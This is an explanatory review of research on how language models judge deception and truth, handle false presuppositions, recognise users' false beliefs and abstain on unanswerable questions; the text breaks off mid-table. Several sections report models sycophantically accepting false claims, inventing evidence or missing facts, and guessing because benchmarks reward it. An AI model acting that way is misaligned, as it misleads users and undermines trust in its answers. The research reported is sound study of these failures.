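A person who says something false may sincerely believe it, and a liar may say something true by accident. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, built a test around this difference. They asked people to write arguments in English or German for a given statement, and to report what they themselves believed. A text counted as deceptive if its author argued against their own belief. The texts about camels, whose humps in fact store fat, include all four combinations:

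| Author's belief | What the text claims | Is the author honest? | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humps store fat | Humps store fat | Yes | Yes |
| Humps store fat | Humps store water | No | No |
| Humps store water | Humps store water | Yes | No |
| Humps store water | Humps store fat | No | Yes |

One small model, Mistral 7B, judged all four authors honest. It called one of the texts about water accurate, and also the text denying that humps store water. The instructions said that authors can hold false beliefs and that intention matters more than factual accuracy, but the model's explanations were mostly about facts. When it wrongly judged an honest author to be lying, its most common reason was that the text misrepresented facts or science.

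With simple instructions, all four models in the main test tended to judge these texts honest, in both languages. Step-by-step prompts made the smaller models call more texts deceptive, but the larger models tended to judge texts honest under every prompt. No prompt made the judgements much more accurate than chance.

The texts may have contained little evidence of whether their writers were lying. Programs trained specifically on these texts also performed near chance, and the usual verbal signs of lying, such as fewer details, were not significantly associated with whether a writer was honest. Someone who argues for a view they don't hold may write much like someone who holds it. If the text contains no evidence either way, a judge's answers can reflect only its bias. A judge that can abstain should do so here, but the models had to choose between lying and not lying.

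### Judging claims instead of speakers

Models do much better when the question is whether a claim is true. A model can't have learned whether a particular guest enjoyed a hotel, but it has probably read a great deal about vaccines. *Misinformation Detection by AI Chatbots and Humans* compared 15 major chatbots with 2,461 people in two preregistered studies, one about politics and one about vaccines. In the politics study, the chatbots distinguished true from false information much more accurately than Democrats or Republicans did. In the vaccine study, they were more accurate than people with favourable, unfavourable or neutral attitudes to vaccines. They also outperformed the pooled judgement of many people, which comes close to the verdicts of professional fact-checkers.

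Many of the chatbots were nevertheless about as biased as people. Some tended to accept information whether or not it was true, and others tended to reject it. The chatbots differed so much that they showed no general tendency to presume that claims are true.

Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* sounds less favourable to the models, but it describes a harder test. Fifteen models had to predict which of six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", the fact-checking site PolitiFact had given each of more than 6,000 political claims. A model could recognise a claim as false and still choose the wrong degree of falsehood. The test also compared the models with professional fact-checkers who had looked into each claim, whereas the misinformation studies compared them with members of the public. The models did better when they received carefully selected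 evidence.

### Who made the claim?

People judge a statement partly by its source. Sperber and colleagues point out that listeners have to consider whether a speaker is competent as well as honest, because a sincere friend can still give bad medical advice. In person, listeners also respond to the speaker's manner, which Levine's evidence suggests is a poor guide to honesty. A model that reads only text avoids this mistake but may make a similar one. When Mistral 7B mistook a deceptive text for a truthful one, it often cited an honest tone, expressions of emotion or a coherent story, all of which a liar can imitate.

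Models also use a source's reputation, as one did when Loru and colleagues showed it only the web addresses of news sites. This can be good reasoning, since a source that has usually been right is more likely to be right again. The misinformation studies found that both people and chatbots also favoured claims with a particular political or vaccine-related slant, which is less defensible. Slant is useful evidence only if claims on one side are false more often, and anyone who assumes this without checking will too easily believe falsehoods from the side they trust more.

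## Do language models challenge false assumptions and recognise false beliefs?

A user can also introduce a claim by presupposing it. The question "Why did the Egyptians build the Great Sphinx east of the Nile?" presupposes the wrong location, since the Sphinx is west of the river, and anyone who answers with a reason accepts the mistake.

Listeners usually accommodate a presupposition if it is plausible. Singh, Fedorenko and colleagues (2014), in *Accommodating presuppositions is inappropriate in implausible contexts*, tested whether they also do so when it is implausible. "The bouncer argued with Bill" presupposes that there was a bouncer, whereas "A bouncer argued with Bill" introduces him. Participants read short texts piece by piece and reported when a text stopped making sense. "The bouncer" was as acceptable as "a bouncer" if Bill had gone to a club, but made less sense than "a bouncer"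 if he had gone to the circus.

How readily people accept a presupposition also depends on the sentence. Most people who read "If John flies to London, his sister will pick him up" would conclude that John has a sister. Those who read "If John is a scuba diver, he will bring his wetsuit" may conclude only that he has a wetsuit if he dives. In *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals*, Azin, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked 120 people and four models to rate how likely the presupposed fact was in 90 such sentences. People based their ratings on both general plausibility and clues from the context. The models matched these ratings unevenly, and those with the most human-like ratings often gave incoherent explanations. Another model judged the explanations, though, and agreed with human experts on only 79 per cent of the points they checked.

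### What people overlook

Many false assumptions are hard to notice. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people say "two", even if they know that the story is about Noah. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. In the original experiment, by Erickson and Mattson, people answered 52 per cent of such questions as if nothing were wrong, despite a warning that some questions might be unanswerable. When they had to mark "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark" as true or false, they missed the error only 27 per cent of the time.

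*The "exaptation" of linguistic implicit strategies* attributes the illusion to the way the question presupposes Moses's voyage and directs attention to the number of animals. Moses's resemblance to Noah also matters, since the illusion disappeared when the question named Nixon instead.

Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020) provide a human baseline in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*. They gave 98 students 40 questions, half of them with a false detail, and told them to choose "can't say" if a question had no answer. The students chose it for 39 per cent of the faulty questions and 11 per cent of the sound ones. They answered 49 per cent of the faulty questions as if they were sound, an error known as the Moses illusion. Ignorance explains some of this, because a separate group of students knew the correct detail only about 70 per cent of the time. Politeness and laziness explain less, because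 "can't say" was always on the screen and paying people for correct answers in later experiments reduced the illusion only slightly.

An early test gave questions of this kind to language models as well as people. One asked which famous artist designed the Sagrada Familia in Madrid, although the church is in Barcelona. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) reports that a version of GPT-3 accepted the false assumption in such questions 72 per cent of the time.

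### From a neutral question to a demand

Even careful people can ask questions with false presuppositions, since they often ask because they don't know enough about the subject. *CREPE* (2022), a test built from questions on an online forum, also examined 48 unanswerable questions that specialists had asked about research papers in their own field, and found false presuppositions in a quarter of them.

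Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, varied how strongly the user seemed to believe a claim. They took about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge and turned each into five requests. This table shows how often three of the six models, with reasoning switched on, disagreed with the false claims:

| Strength | What the user writes, for the claim about the Sphinx | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | GPT-OSS 20B |
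|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Asks whether it is east of the Nile | 84% | 79% | 79% |
| Mild | Has heard that it is, and asks to know more | 79% | 71% | 69% |
| Unequivocal | Calls this widely accepted, and asks for evidence | 76% | 67% | 63% |
| Writing request | Mentions credible sources, and asks for help with an article confirming it | 70% | 61% | 50% |
| Writing demand | Demands a report confirming it | 59% | 63% | 30% |

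Reasoning raised the models' overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but they still left 26 to 42 per cent of the false claims unchallenged. That range overstates how often the models accepted a false presupposition, because it counts neutral replies as well as agreement and includes neutral questions, which presuppose nothing about the claim. Even on the neutral questions, the models failed to reject 15 to 21 per cent of the false claims, probably in many cases because they didn't know the answer. Most of the claims came from a game that rewarded players for writing deceptive ones.

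The share of false claims the models rejected fell further from that starting point when the user appeared to believe them. Across the six models, a mild hint reduced it by 5 to 10 percentage points, calling the claim widely accepted reduced it by 8 to 15, and the strongest wording reduced it by 16 to 49. Stronger wording also made the models more willing to agree with true claims, which raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on them from 80 to 91 per cent.

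Reasoning also helped more when the user demanded a report than its average effect suggests. Five of the six models gained more from reasoning on these demands than on neutral questions. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it raised the share of false claims rejected by over 13 percentage points on the demands, but by only 1 point on the neutral questions.

The models did badly on mixed claims, which are neither simply true nor simply false. A neutral reply is correct for a mixed claim but counts as a mistake for a true or false one. Reasoning made the models take sides more often, which can improve their scores on clear claims and lower them on mixed ones. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy rose from 70 to 83 per cent on true claims and fell from 19 to 5 per cent on mixed ones. No model with reasoning got more than 18 per cent of the mixed claims right. This barely affects the overall scores because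 only about 160 of the claims were mixed, judging by the published percentages.

### Assumption or assignment?

The two strongest kinds of request ask the model to write something supporting the claim. A model may treat this as an assignment, like a student told to argue one side of a debate, so its compliance may not mean that it failed to recognise the claim as false. In five of the six models (all but GPT-5 Mini), more than half of the total fall came after the requests changed from questions to writing tasks.

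Even the question about evidence covers only one side, so the mild version is the best test of whether a model detects a false assumption. Some of the other wordings aren't presuppositions in the linguistic sense either. "It is widely accepted that the Sphinx is east of the Nile" asserts that people accept the claim, and a speaker who denies that sentence isn't committed to the Sphinx being east of the Nile.

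Even if the models treated the requests as assignments, that doesn't excuse everything they wrote. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 replies in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B supported a false claim, and the reasoning behind them. In 43 per cent of cases, the model selected convenient facts, left out contrary ones or misrepresented the evidence. A debating student might do some of that. But in about 12 per cent of cases, nearly always in response to a writing task, the model invented evidence, which makes for a bad report whatever its purpose.

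Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by asking for the article and then, in the same conversation, asking whether the claim is true. A model that was only carrying out an assignment should say that the claim isn't true.

### Newer models and different questions

Recent models still miss many false premises. *Quantum-Audit* (2026) includes 350 questions about quantum computing that contain an error. One is based on the false assumption that Shor's algorithm, a method for problems such as factoring whole numbers, can solve every problem in a much larger class called NP-complete. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly handled 66 per cent of these questions and GPT-5.2 Pro 65 per cent. Both scored about 80 per cent on ordinary open-ended questions about the same field, so lack of knowledge probably doesn't fully explain their errors, although the two sets contain different questions.

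*RPCBench* (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5, on requests for recommendations. The models detected about half of the flawed premises on average, and Gemini 3.1 Pro detected the most, at 60 per cent. When a model detected a flaw, it could usually locate it and respond sensibly.

The same test paired each of 400 flawed requests with a sound version, a control that many other tests lack. On average, the models objected to 49 per cent of the flawed requests and only 0.55 per cent of the sound ones. If we treat an objection as a detection, those averages give a d′ of about 2.5 and a criterion of about 1.3. The models may have discriminated well but seldom objected without strong evidence, or half of the flaws may have been obvious and the models failed to detect the rest at all. The averages can't distinguish these explanations, and only the first implies that objecting more readily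 would help.

The students in the Moses experiment objected to fewer of the faulty questions than the models did, and to more of the sound ones. This doesn't show that models are better than people, because the questions were different and the students knew that some of theirs would be faulty.

### When the user asks only about their own belief

Sometimes a user needs a model to recognise that someone holds a false belief. A tutor has to know what a student has misunderstood before correcting it, and a doctor may need to record what a patient believes. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, introduced a test of this ability called KaBLE. It uses 1,000 sentences, half true and half altered to be false, to build 13,000 questions. In one task, the user says "I believe that" followed by one of the sentences, then asks, "Do I believe that?" The right answer is always "yes",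 even when the sentence is false, because the question is only about what the user believes.

A larger version of the study, covering 24 models, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. Dolan (2025), in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth and belief*, reports that GPT-4o confirmed 98.2 per cent of the true beliefs but only 64.4 per cent of the false ones. DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90 per cent to 14.4 per cent. The models could usually identify false claims when asked to check the facts, and Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) reports that the newer ones were right about 91 per cent of the time.

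When a user asked only whether they believed a false claim, the models corrected the claim. Some press accounts reported the opposite. Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion* says that the models "systematically failed to correct the false belief". James Zou, who led the research with Suzgun, gives an example in Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief*. He says that if a user who believes that humans use only 10 per cent of their brains asks what fraction they believe people use, ChatGPT explains that the idea is a myth and doesn't acknowledge the belief.

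These accounts call for opposite remedies, so it matters which is right. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, gave the same task to ten open models, including four from the Qwen 3.5 series. When the prompts used phrases such as "I believe" and "I think", the models confirmed 48 per cent of the false beliefs. Instructing the models to check the facts first reduced this to 37 per cent, while reminding them that the job was not fact-checking raised it to 81 per cent. The models could evidently do the task, but many had been answering a different question. Gemma 3 12B, for example, began one explanation with "The question asks if the statement within it is true."

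That misreading is understandable, because nobody normally says "I believe X" and then asks "Do I believe X?", so a cooperative listener might look for a more sensible question. But the oddness of the question doesn't explain why the newer models in the larger study answered "yes" for 95 per cent of other people's false beliefs and only 63 per cent of the user's own, since "Mary believes X. Does Mary believe X?" is just as odd. Perhaps the models try to correct the user's mistake but not Mary's, because she isn't part of the conversation.

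Wording makes a large difference. In Nguyen and Salim's study, the gap between true and false beliefs was 28 points for "I believe" and 50 for "I vaguely remember". The gap reversed for "I seriously doubt", with the models confirming doubts about true claims less often than doubts about false ones. Fact-checking would produce this reversal, since a doubt looks mistaken when the claim is true. Dolan reports that Llama 3.3 70B fell from 94 to 64 per cent on false beliefs when the question became "Do I *really* believe that?" Some of that fall may reflect a reasonable reading of the question, since "really" invites second thoughts in ordinary English.

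The models also differed widely. With "yes" as the first option, Llama 3.3 70B confirmed 93 per cent of false beliefs, while Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, a newer model, confirmed 33 per cent. After the reminder not to check facts, both scored at least 96 per cent. Neither study included the leading closed models of 2026.

Nguyen and Salim also looked for a cause inside the models. A mechanism called attention determines how much each earlier word influences the next one. Nine of the ten models gave the false claim significantly more attention when they then answered wrongly. When the researchers weakened this attention in Llama 3.1 8B, it confirmed 71 per cent of false beliefs, up from 59, while its accuracy at spotting false claims fell only from 83 to 80 per cent. The same change brought little or no improvement in the other models, so attention to the claim is at most part of the explanation.

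The nearest available human figure comes from a classic test in which a character puts an object somewhere and leaves, and someone else moves it. People then have to say where the character thinks it is. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier finding that they get this right 83 per cent of the time. Human results for this exact task would be more informative, because people in the classic test have to work out the character's belief from the story, whereas the user in KaBLE has just stated it.

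### Why sycophancy explains only part of this

Accepting a false assumption and refusing to confirm that a user holds a false belief are opposite mistakes. A model that corrected every falsehood would reject all the false claims in Sathyanathan and colleagues' study, but if it also answered "no" whenever a user stated a false belief and asked whether they held it, it would fail every such item in KaBLE. A model that agreed with everything would accept all the false claims and pass those KaBLE items. Making models more willing to correct users could therefore reduce the first mistake and increase the second.

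In Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify*, the management researcher Carlos Carrasco-Farré recommends that models first recognise the user's belief and then check the fact. For example, if a user believes that people use only 10 per cent of their brains, a model could confirm that the user holds this belief and add that it is a myth.

Sycophancy is an obvious explanation for why models accept these assumptions. Sathyanathan and colleagues suggest that models treat agreement as what the user wants, which fits the fact that models agreed more when the wording was stronger. Training can make this worse. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, researchers trained models to sound warmer. When users added a wrong belief to a question, such as that the capital of France is London, the warm models'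 error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. But it was already about 7 points higher on plain questions, so only about 4 points of the difference came from the user's belief.

Sycophancy can't explain the KaBLE results, in which models contradict users about what the users themselves believe. A model can also accept a false assumption without being sycophantic. People who answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark aren't trying to please anyone, and a model may likewise name the designer of "the Sagrada Familia in Madrid" without detecting the wrong city.

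A model's knowledge of the subject also affects whether it accepts false statements. Kelley's *Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* describes a University of Arizona study in which researchers repeated false statements to seven older models during long conversations. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm the falsehoods and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least likely. All seven were more susceptible on obscure topics, which a tendency to agree with the user would not by itself explain. Some accepted a statement at one point and rejected it at another.

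A user's conviction may have little effect on whether models reject very familiar falsehoods. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions* tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 on eleven well-known myths. All three rejected every myth, even when the user posed as a convinced believer, but their replies to the believer were more complicated and harder to read.

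## Do language models leave unanswerable questions open?

A false assumption is only one reason why a question may have no good answer. The user may have left something out, or nobody may know. Sometimes there is a perfectly good answer, but the model hasn't learned it. Each case calls for a different reply:

| Problem | Example | A good reply |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows | How many children did Homer have? | No reliable record survives. |
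| Information is missing | The vet prescribed my dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram. How much should I give her? | How much does she weigh? |
| The premise is false | Why did the Egyptians build the Great Sphinx east of the Nile? | It is west of the Nile. |
| The model lacks the answer | When is this little-known computer scientist's birthday? | I don't know. |

Only the last question has an answer that the user could look up elsewhere. It also tests a different ability. A model that detects the missing weight has enough information to rule out naming a dose, but to decide whether to name the birthday, it has to estimate how likely its best guess is to be right. A model could be good at only one of these tasks.

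A model may also decline because an answer would be dangerous, for instance when a user asks how to make a poison. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this safety refusal in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*. A model can refuse for safety even if it knows the answer, whereas it abstains when it has no reliable answer. Changing how readily a model abstains can also affect its safety refusals.

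### How often models abstain

*AbstentionBench* covers the first three kinds of question in the table, along with matters of opinion, questions whose meaning is unclear and questions about events after a model's training. It tests 20 models, some of them the same model at different stages of training, on 20 sets of questions. Recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains, was close to perfect on one set of questions with no known answer and close to zero on MediQ, a medical set. Larger models were hardly better. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well on average.

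Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24 per cent on average, but this figure comes from only two comparisons. One compared a DeepSeek R1 version of Llama 3.3 70B with the ordinary Llama model, and the other compared s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B, the ordinary model it was made from. Comparing models within these pairs rules out many other explanations, but two pairs can't show that reasoning training always has this effect.

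*AbstentionBench* also compared the versions of Tülu 3 that its developers published after each stage of training, and found that abstention fell after the stage that rewarded checkable answers. When the researchers let s1.1 reason for longer, its accuracy on maths and science rose, while its abstention stayed level or fell. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

*LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026), presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, tested whether models abstain when no listed answer is correct. The researchers took multiple-choice medical questions, removed the correct option, added "I abstain", and described the choice as safety-critical, with consequences for patients. Leading models still rarely abstained, even when the researchers hid the question itself. Picking the closest remaining option, as exam candidates learn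 to do, might explain this when the question was visible, but not when it was hidden, because the models then had no way to judge which option was closest. The researchers contrast the models' behavior with clinical norms, which describe what doctors should do, not what they actually do.

Some newer models abstain much more often if the instructions mention the possibility. Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, tested 16 models on 1,404 pairs of questions about simulated videos of moving objects. One question in each pair has an answer and the other doesn't. In half of the pairs, the second video hides the outcome behind a wall or stops too soon. In the other half, the video stays the same but the question changes, for example to ask about a ball of a colour that never appears. This table shows how often five of the models abstained, first with ordinary instructions and then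 with instructions to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient:

| Model | Unanswerable, ordinary instructions | Unanswerable, "I don't know" allowed | Answerable, "I don't know" allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 83% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 18% | 64% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 10% | 57% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 78% | 4.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 43% | 76% | 25.6% |

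For most models, the instruction caused few needless abstentions and hardly changed accuracy on the answerable questions. The small Gemma model, however, abstained on a quarter of them.

Pramono and colleagues examined about 100 unsupported answers from each of six models, and 87 to 99 per cent of them described things that the video didn't show. Some of the low figures in the first column would be less worrying if the models had taken the questions as requests for predictions. A viewer might reasonably do that when a video stops with a ball still falling, but a prediction wouldn't need invented observations.

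Reasoning had mixed effects in the same study. Under ordinary instructions, Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on 49 per cent of the unanswerable questions with reasoning and 34 per cent without it. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL abstained on 29 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for the version without reasoning. GPT-5 abstained on about a tenth with either high reasoning or none. The effect seems to depend on how developers train a model to reason.

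These tests compare models' answers with an answer key, not with people's answers. The students who answered trick questions about Moses and the Ark provide a rough human comparison, but only for false premises. They also answered many questions they should have left open.

### Doubts that disappear before the answer

Reasoning models often point out that a question is missing information and then answer it anyway. In one example from *AbstentionOPSD*, a payphone call lasts 36 minutes and costs 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but the question doesn't give the rate for the first 16 minutes. A model will typically note this in its reasoning, make up a rate and state an exact price. When Qwen3-4B explicitly noted that a fact was missing, it still made up an answer more than 40% of the time.

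Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, tested five reasoning models on maths problems that were unanswerable, often because a key fact was missing. They told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked sufficient information. The models did so for between 17 and 54 per cent of the problems. When a model failed to do so, it either invented the information it needed, such as a $9.99 handling charge that was not in the problem, or repeated the same reasoning until it reached the length limit.

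To test whether the models had detected the flaw, the researchers interrupted their reasoning and demanded an answer. In more than half the cases where a model had kept repeating its reasoning, it could give a correct "I don't know" at one of these interruptions. The models could also often explain why the problem was unanswerable, but these explanations are weaker evidence because asking a model why a problem is unanswerable reveals that it is. Liu and colleagues also trained probes on the models' internal activity during reasoning. By the end of the reasoning, most of the probes distinguished answerable from unanswerable problems with more than 80 per cent accuracy.

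The study's title overstates the evidence by implying that the models knew better than to answer. When the researchers interrupted runs that did not end in a correct abstention, the models were less confident in "I don't know", and chose it less often, than in runs that did. The models seem to have had some doubt in both cases, but less when they failed.

Other experiments suggest that a model's confidence does influence whether it abstains. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They recorded the probability the model assigned to its chosen option, and adjusted these probabilities to match its accuracy on a separate set of questions. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The less confident GPT-4o had been the first time, the more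 often it abstained. At a confidence of 77 per cent, it was equally likely to answer or abstain. Confidence predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty or topic, though much of the variation remained unexplained.

A correlation like this could have some other cause, so the researchers also altered the internal activity of one model, Gemma 3 27B. They measured how its activity differed between questions where it was more confident and those where it was less confident, then added or subtracted that difference while it answered new questions. The model abstained on 66.5 per cent of the new questions when pushed towards low confidence, and on 7 per cent when pushed towards high confidence.

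This is strong evidence that the researchers found something that controls abstention, but it may not be confidence alone. They measured confidence by how much more probability the model gave its best answer than it gave the option to abstain, so the difference they added may have contained a tendency to choose "abstain" as well as doubt about the answer.

Kumaran and colleagues found that confidence affects abstention, while Liu and colleagues found that models often fail to act on doubt. These findings are compatible because the experiments differed. In Kumaran's experiments, GPT-4o and Gemma had to reply at once with a single number, and one of the available numbers meant "abstain". Liu's reasoning models wrote thousands of words first, which gave them many opportunities to invent a missing fact. Every question in Kumaran's experiments also had a correct answer, so the models had to judge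 their own knowledge rather than find a flaw in the question.

Lim and colleagues reported a similar way to control abstention that works for several kinds of question. They measured how three models' internal activity differed between answerable and unanswerable questions in three sets, which covered missing evidence, unsolvable maths and false premises. They then extracted what the three differences had in common. Adding this component made the models abstain on 78 to 100 per cent of the answerable questions from these sets that they had previously answered, and on 88 to 93 per cent of questions from a trivia quiz that was not used to find the component.

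More abstention didn't make the models more truthful. One quiz question asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony. The answer is Cleopatra, but the altered Llama 3.1 replied that there was no record of any such person, and Gemma 3 said that neither man had children. These replies count as abstentions because they reject the question, but they are false.

### Why guessing pays

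In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Kalai and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. They use this example to explain why models produce plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations, instead of abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues begin their explanation with pretraining. A model can learn spelling patterns from many examples, but nothing about a person's name reveals their birthday, so the model can't work out a birthday it hasn't seen. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text is a good estimate of the total probability of facts that don't appear at all. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays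 wrong, even if the training text contains no errors. This assumes that the model's probabilities are well calibrated, as pretraining tends to make them. A program that always replied "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would be very bad at predicting text.

Later training could teach the model to abstain on these questions. According to Kalai and colleagues, it often doesn't, because developers want high scores on well-known tests, and most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this scoring, even a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

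They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If p is the chance that the model's answer is right, then

expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t, so a model that wants the best score should answer only if its confidence exceeds the threshold. Suppose that t is 0.75 and a model is 60 per cent confident. A wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives this penalty as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) The expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6, so the model should abstain. The same model should answer under more lenient rules:

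| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score for answering at 60% confidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

Some exams for people work in a similar way. India's engineering entrance exam, the JEE, has penalised wrong answers, as did the American SAT in earlier years. The instructions state the grading rule, so candidates can work out how confident they should be before they guess. Most earlier hallucination tests that penalised errors didn't tell the model about the penalty.

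Results for two OpenAI models show how much the grading rule matters. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares them on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The first three columns of figures below are published percentages, and the last three are the scores that they would produce per 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
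|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |

With no penalty, o4-mini scores slightly higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. With either penalty, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores far higher, but both models would have done better by abstaining on every question, which scores zero. The comparison is a little unfair to them, because nobody had told them about a penalty.

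The theory explains why guessing is rewarded, but it doesn't show how much of the problem comes from test scores. Developers don't have to train a model with the scoring rule that a public test uses, and OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini although it scored lower than its predecessor on plain accuracy. The Tülu models abstained less after training with checkable rewards, which is more direct evidence that rewards matter. The argument also applies better to answerable questions whose answers a model doesn't know than to faulty questions. If a test includes questions with missing information and marks "I don't know" as the right answer, guessing doesn't improve the score on those questions, even without a penalty for wrong answers. A later version of the argument appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

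Abstaining also loses right answers, and GPT-4o lost many in the confidence experiments. When it had to answer, it got 637 of the 1,000 questions right and 363 wrong. When it could abstain, it got 300 right and 134 wrong, and abstained on 566. It therefore gave up 337 right answers to avoid 229 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 1.5 times the reward for a right one. This corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 60 per cent. The instructions had encouraged caution by falsely suggesting that some questions might have no correct option.

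Kumaran and colleagues also tried stating a confidence threshold, much as Kalai's team propose, but without any penalty. All four models they analysed abstained more as the threshold rose, but they didn't follow it exactly. When GPT-4o was 80 per cent confident, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only 46 per cent. Only DeepSeek's model gave its own confidence and the stated threshold about equal weight. A test with stated thresholds would therefore measure both how well a model follows the instruction and how well it judges its own knowledge.

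### Training models to abstain

The easiest remedy is to tell the model when not to answer. *AbstentionBench* found that a standing instruction describing these cases made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, without significantly reducing precision. But the effect lasts only while the instruction is present, and models still answer some unanswerable questions.

*AbstentionOPSD* describes a way to build the instruction into the model. Researchers made a frozen copy of a reasoning model and told it to answer if a question was answerable and abstain if it wasn't. They then trained the original, which had no such instruction, to assign the same probabilities to each next word as the copy did. The training used only the payphone problem, with 32 attempts in each of ten rounds, and nobody had to supply a correct answer. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on 744 new questions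 about maths, history and science:

| Version | Unanswerable, correct abstention | Answerable, correct answer | Answerable, needless abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.0% | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| With the instruction | 74.8% | 90.3% | 0.6% |
| Trained on 1,120 problems | 76.7% | 90.0% | 0.9% |
| Trained on the payphone problem | 86.1% | 87.1% | 3.2% |

Training on the single payphone problem gave the most correct abstentions, but also the most needless ones and the lowest accuracy on answerable questions. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many unanswerable questions users ask. More than half of the test questions were unanswerable. If fewer than about 8 per cent were, the trained model would handle fewer questions correctly than the original. With the instruction alone, that threshold is about 1 per cent. Developers might still prefer the trained model, since a needless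 "I don't know" usually does less harm than an invented answer.

The gain from training depends on the problem used. The researchers trained six other copies of Qwen3-4B, each on a different unanswerable problem. The copy trained on the payphone problem scored 86.6 per cent overall, four of the others scored 82 to 84 per cent, and the last two scored 67 to 68 per cent, hardly better than the original model. Training on a version of the payphone problem that included the missing rate didn't help. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, did slightly better with the instruction than after training.

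Liu and colleagues intervened while the model reasoned, without changing its training. Their system uses a probe to monitor whether the model seems to have recognised a problem as unanswerable, and if so steers it towards abstaining. For the weakest of their five models, a version of Llama 8B, this raised abstention on the faulty maths problems from 17 to 61 per cent. In 53 per cent of cases, the model also gave the right reason. Accuracy on answerable problems in the same set changed little across the five models, by between −2.5 and +0.7 percentage points. However, the researchers had trained the probe on problems from the same collection, and users' questions are more varied.

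### How wording changes abstention

Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning can greatly change how often a model abstains. Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B the threshold instruction that had worked for GPT-4o, and Gemma abstained less than 5 per cent of the time at most thresholds. They then had another model write 20 paraphrases. With the best of these, Gemma abstained on every question when the threshold was 100 per cent. A low abstention rate under a single wording may therefore underestimate a model's ability to abstain.

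Earlier statements in the conversation also matter. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, collected questions that four open models had answered wrongly from memory. They asked each question again with a set of passages and inserted the model's wrong answer into the conversation. In one version, the answer followed the words "The answer is" in an earlier reply from the model. In another, the user was certain of the answer and asked the model to confirm it. This part of the study gave the models the passages directly, so differences in searching can't explain the results.

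Some of the passages were on the right topic but didn't contain the answer, so abstaining was usually sensible. This table shows how the two versions changed the abstention rate with these passages, compared with no inserted answer:

| Model | Earlier confident reply | Insistent user |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | −31.9 points | −1.5 points |
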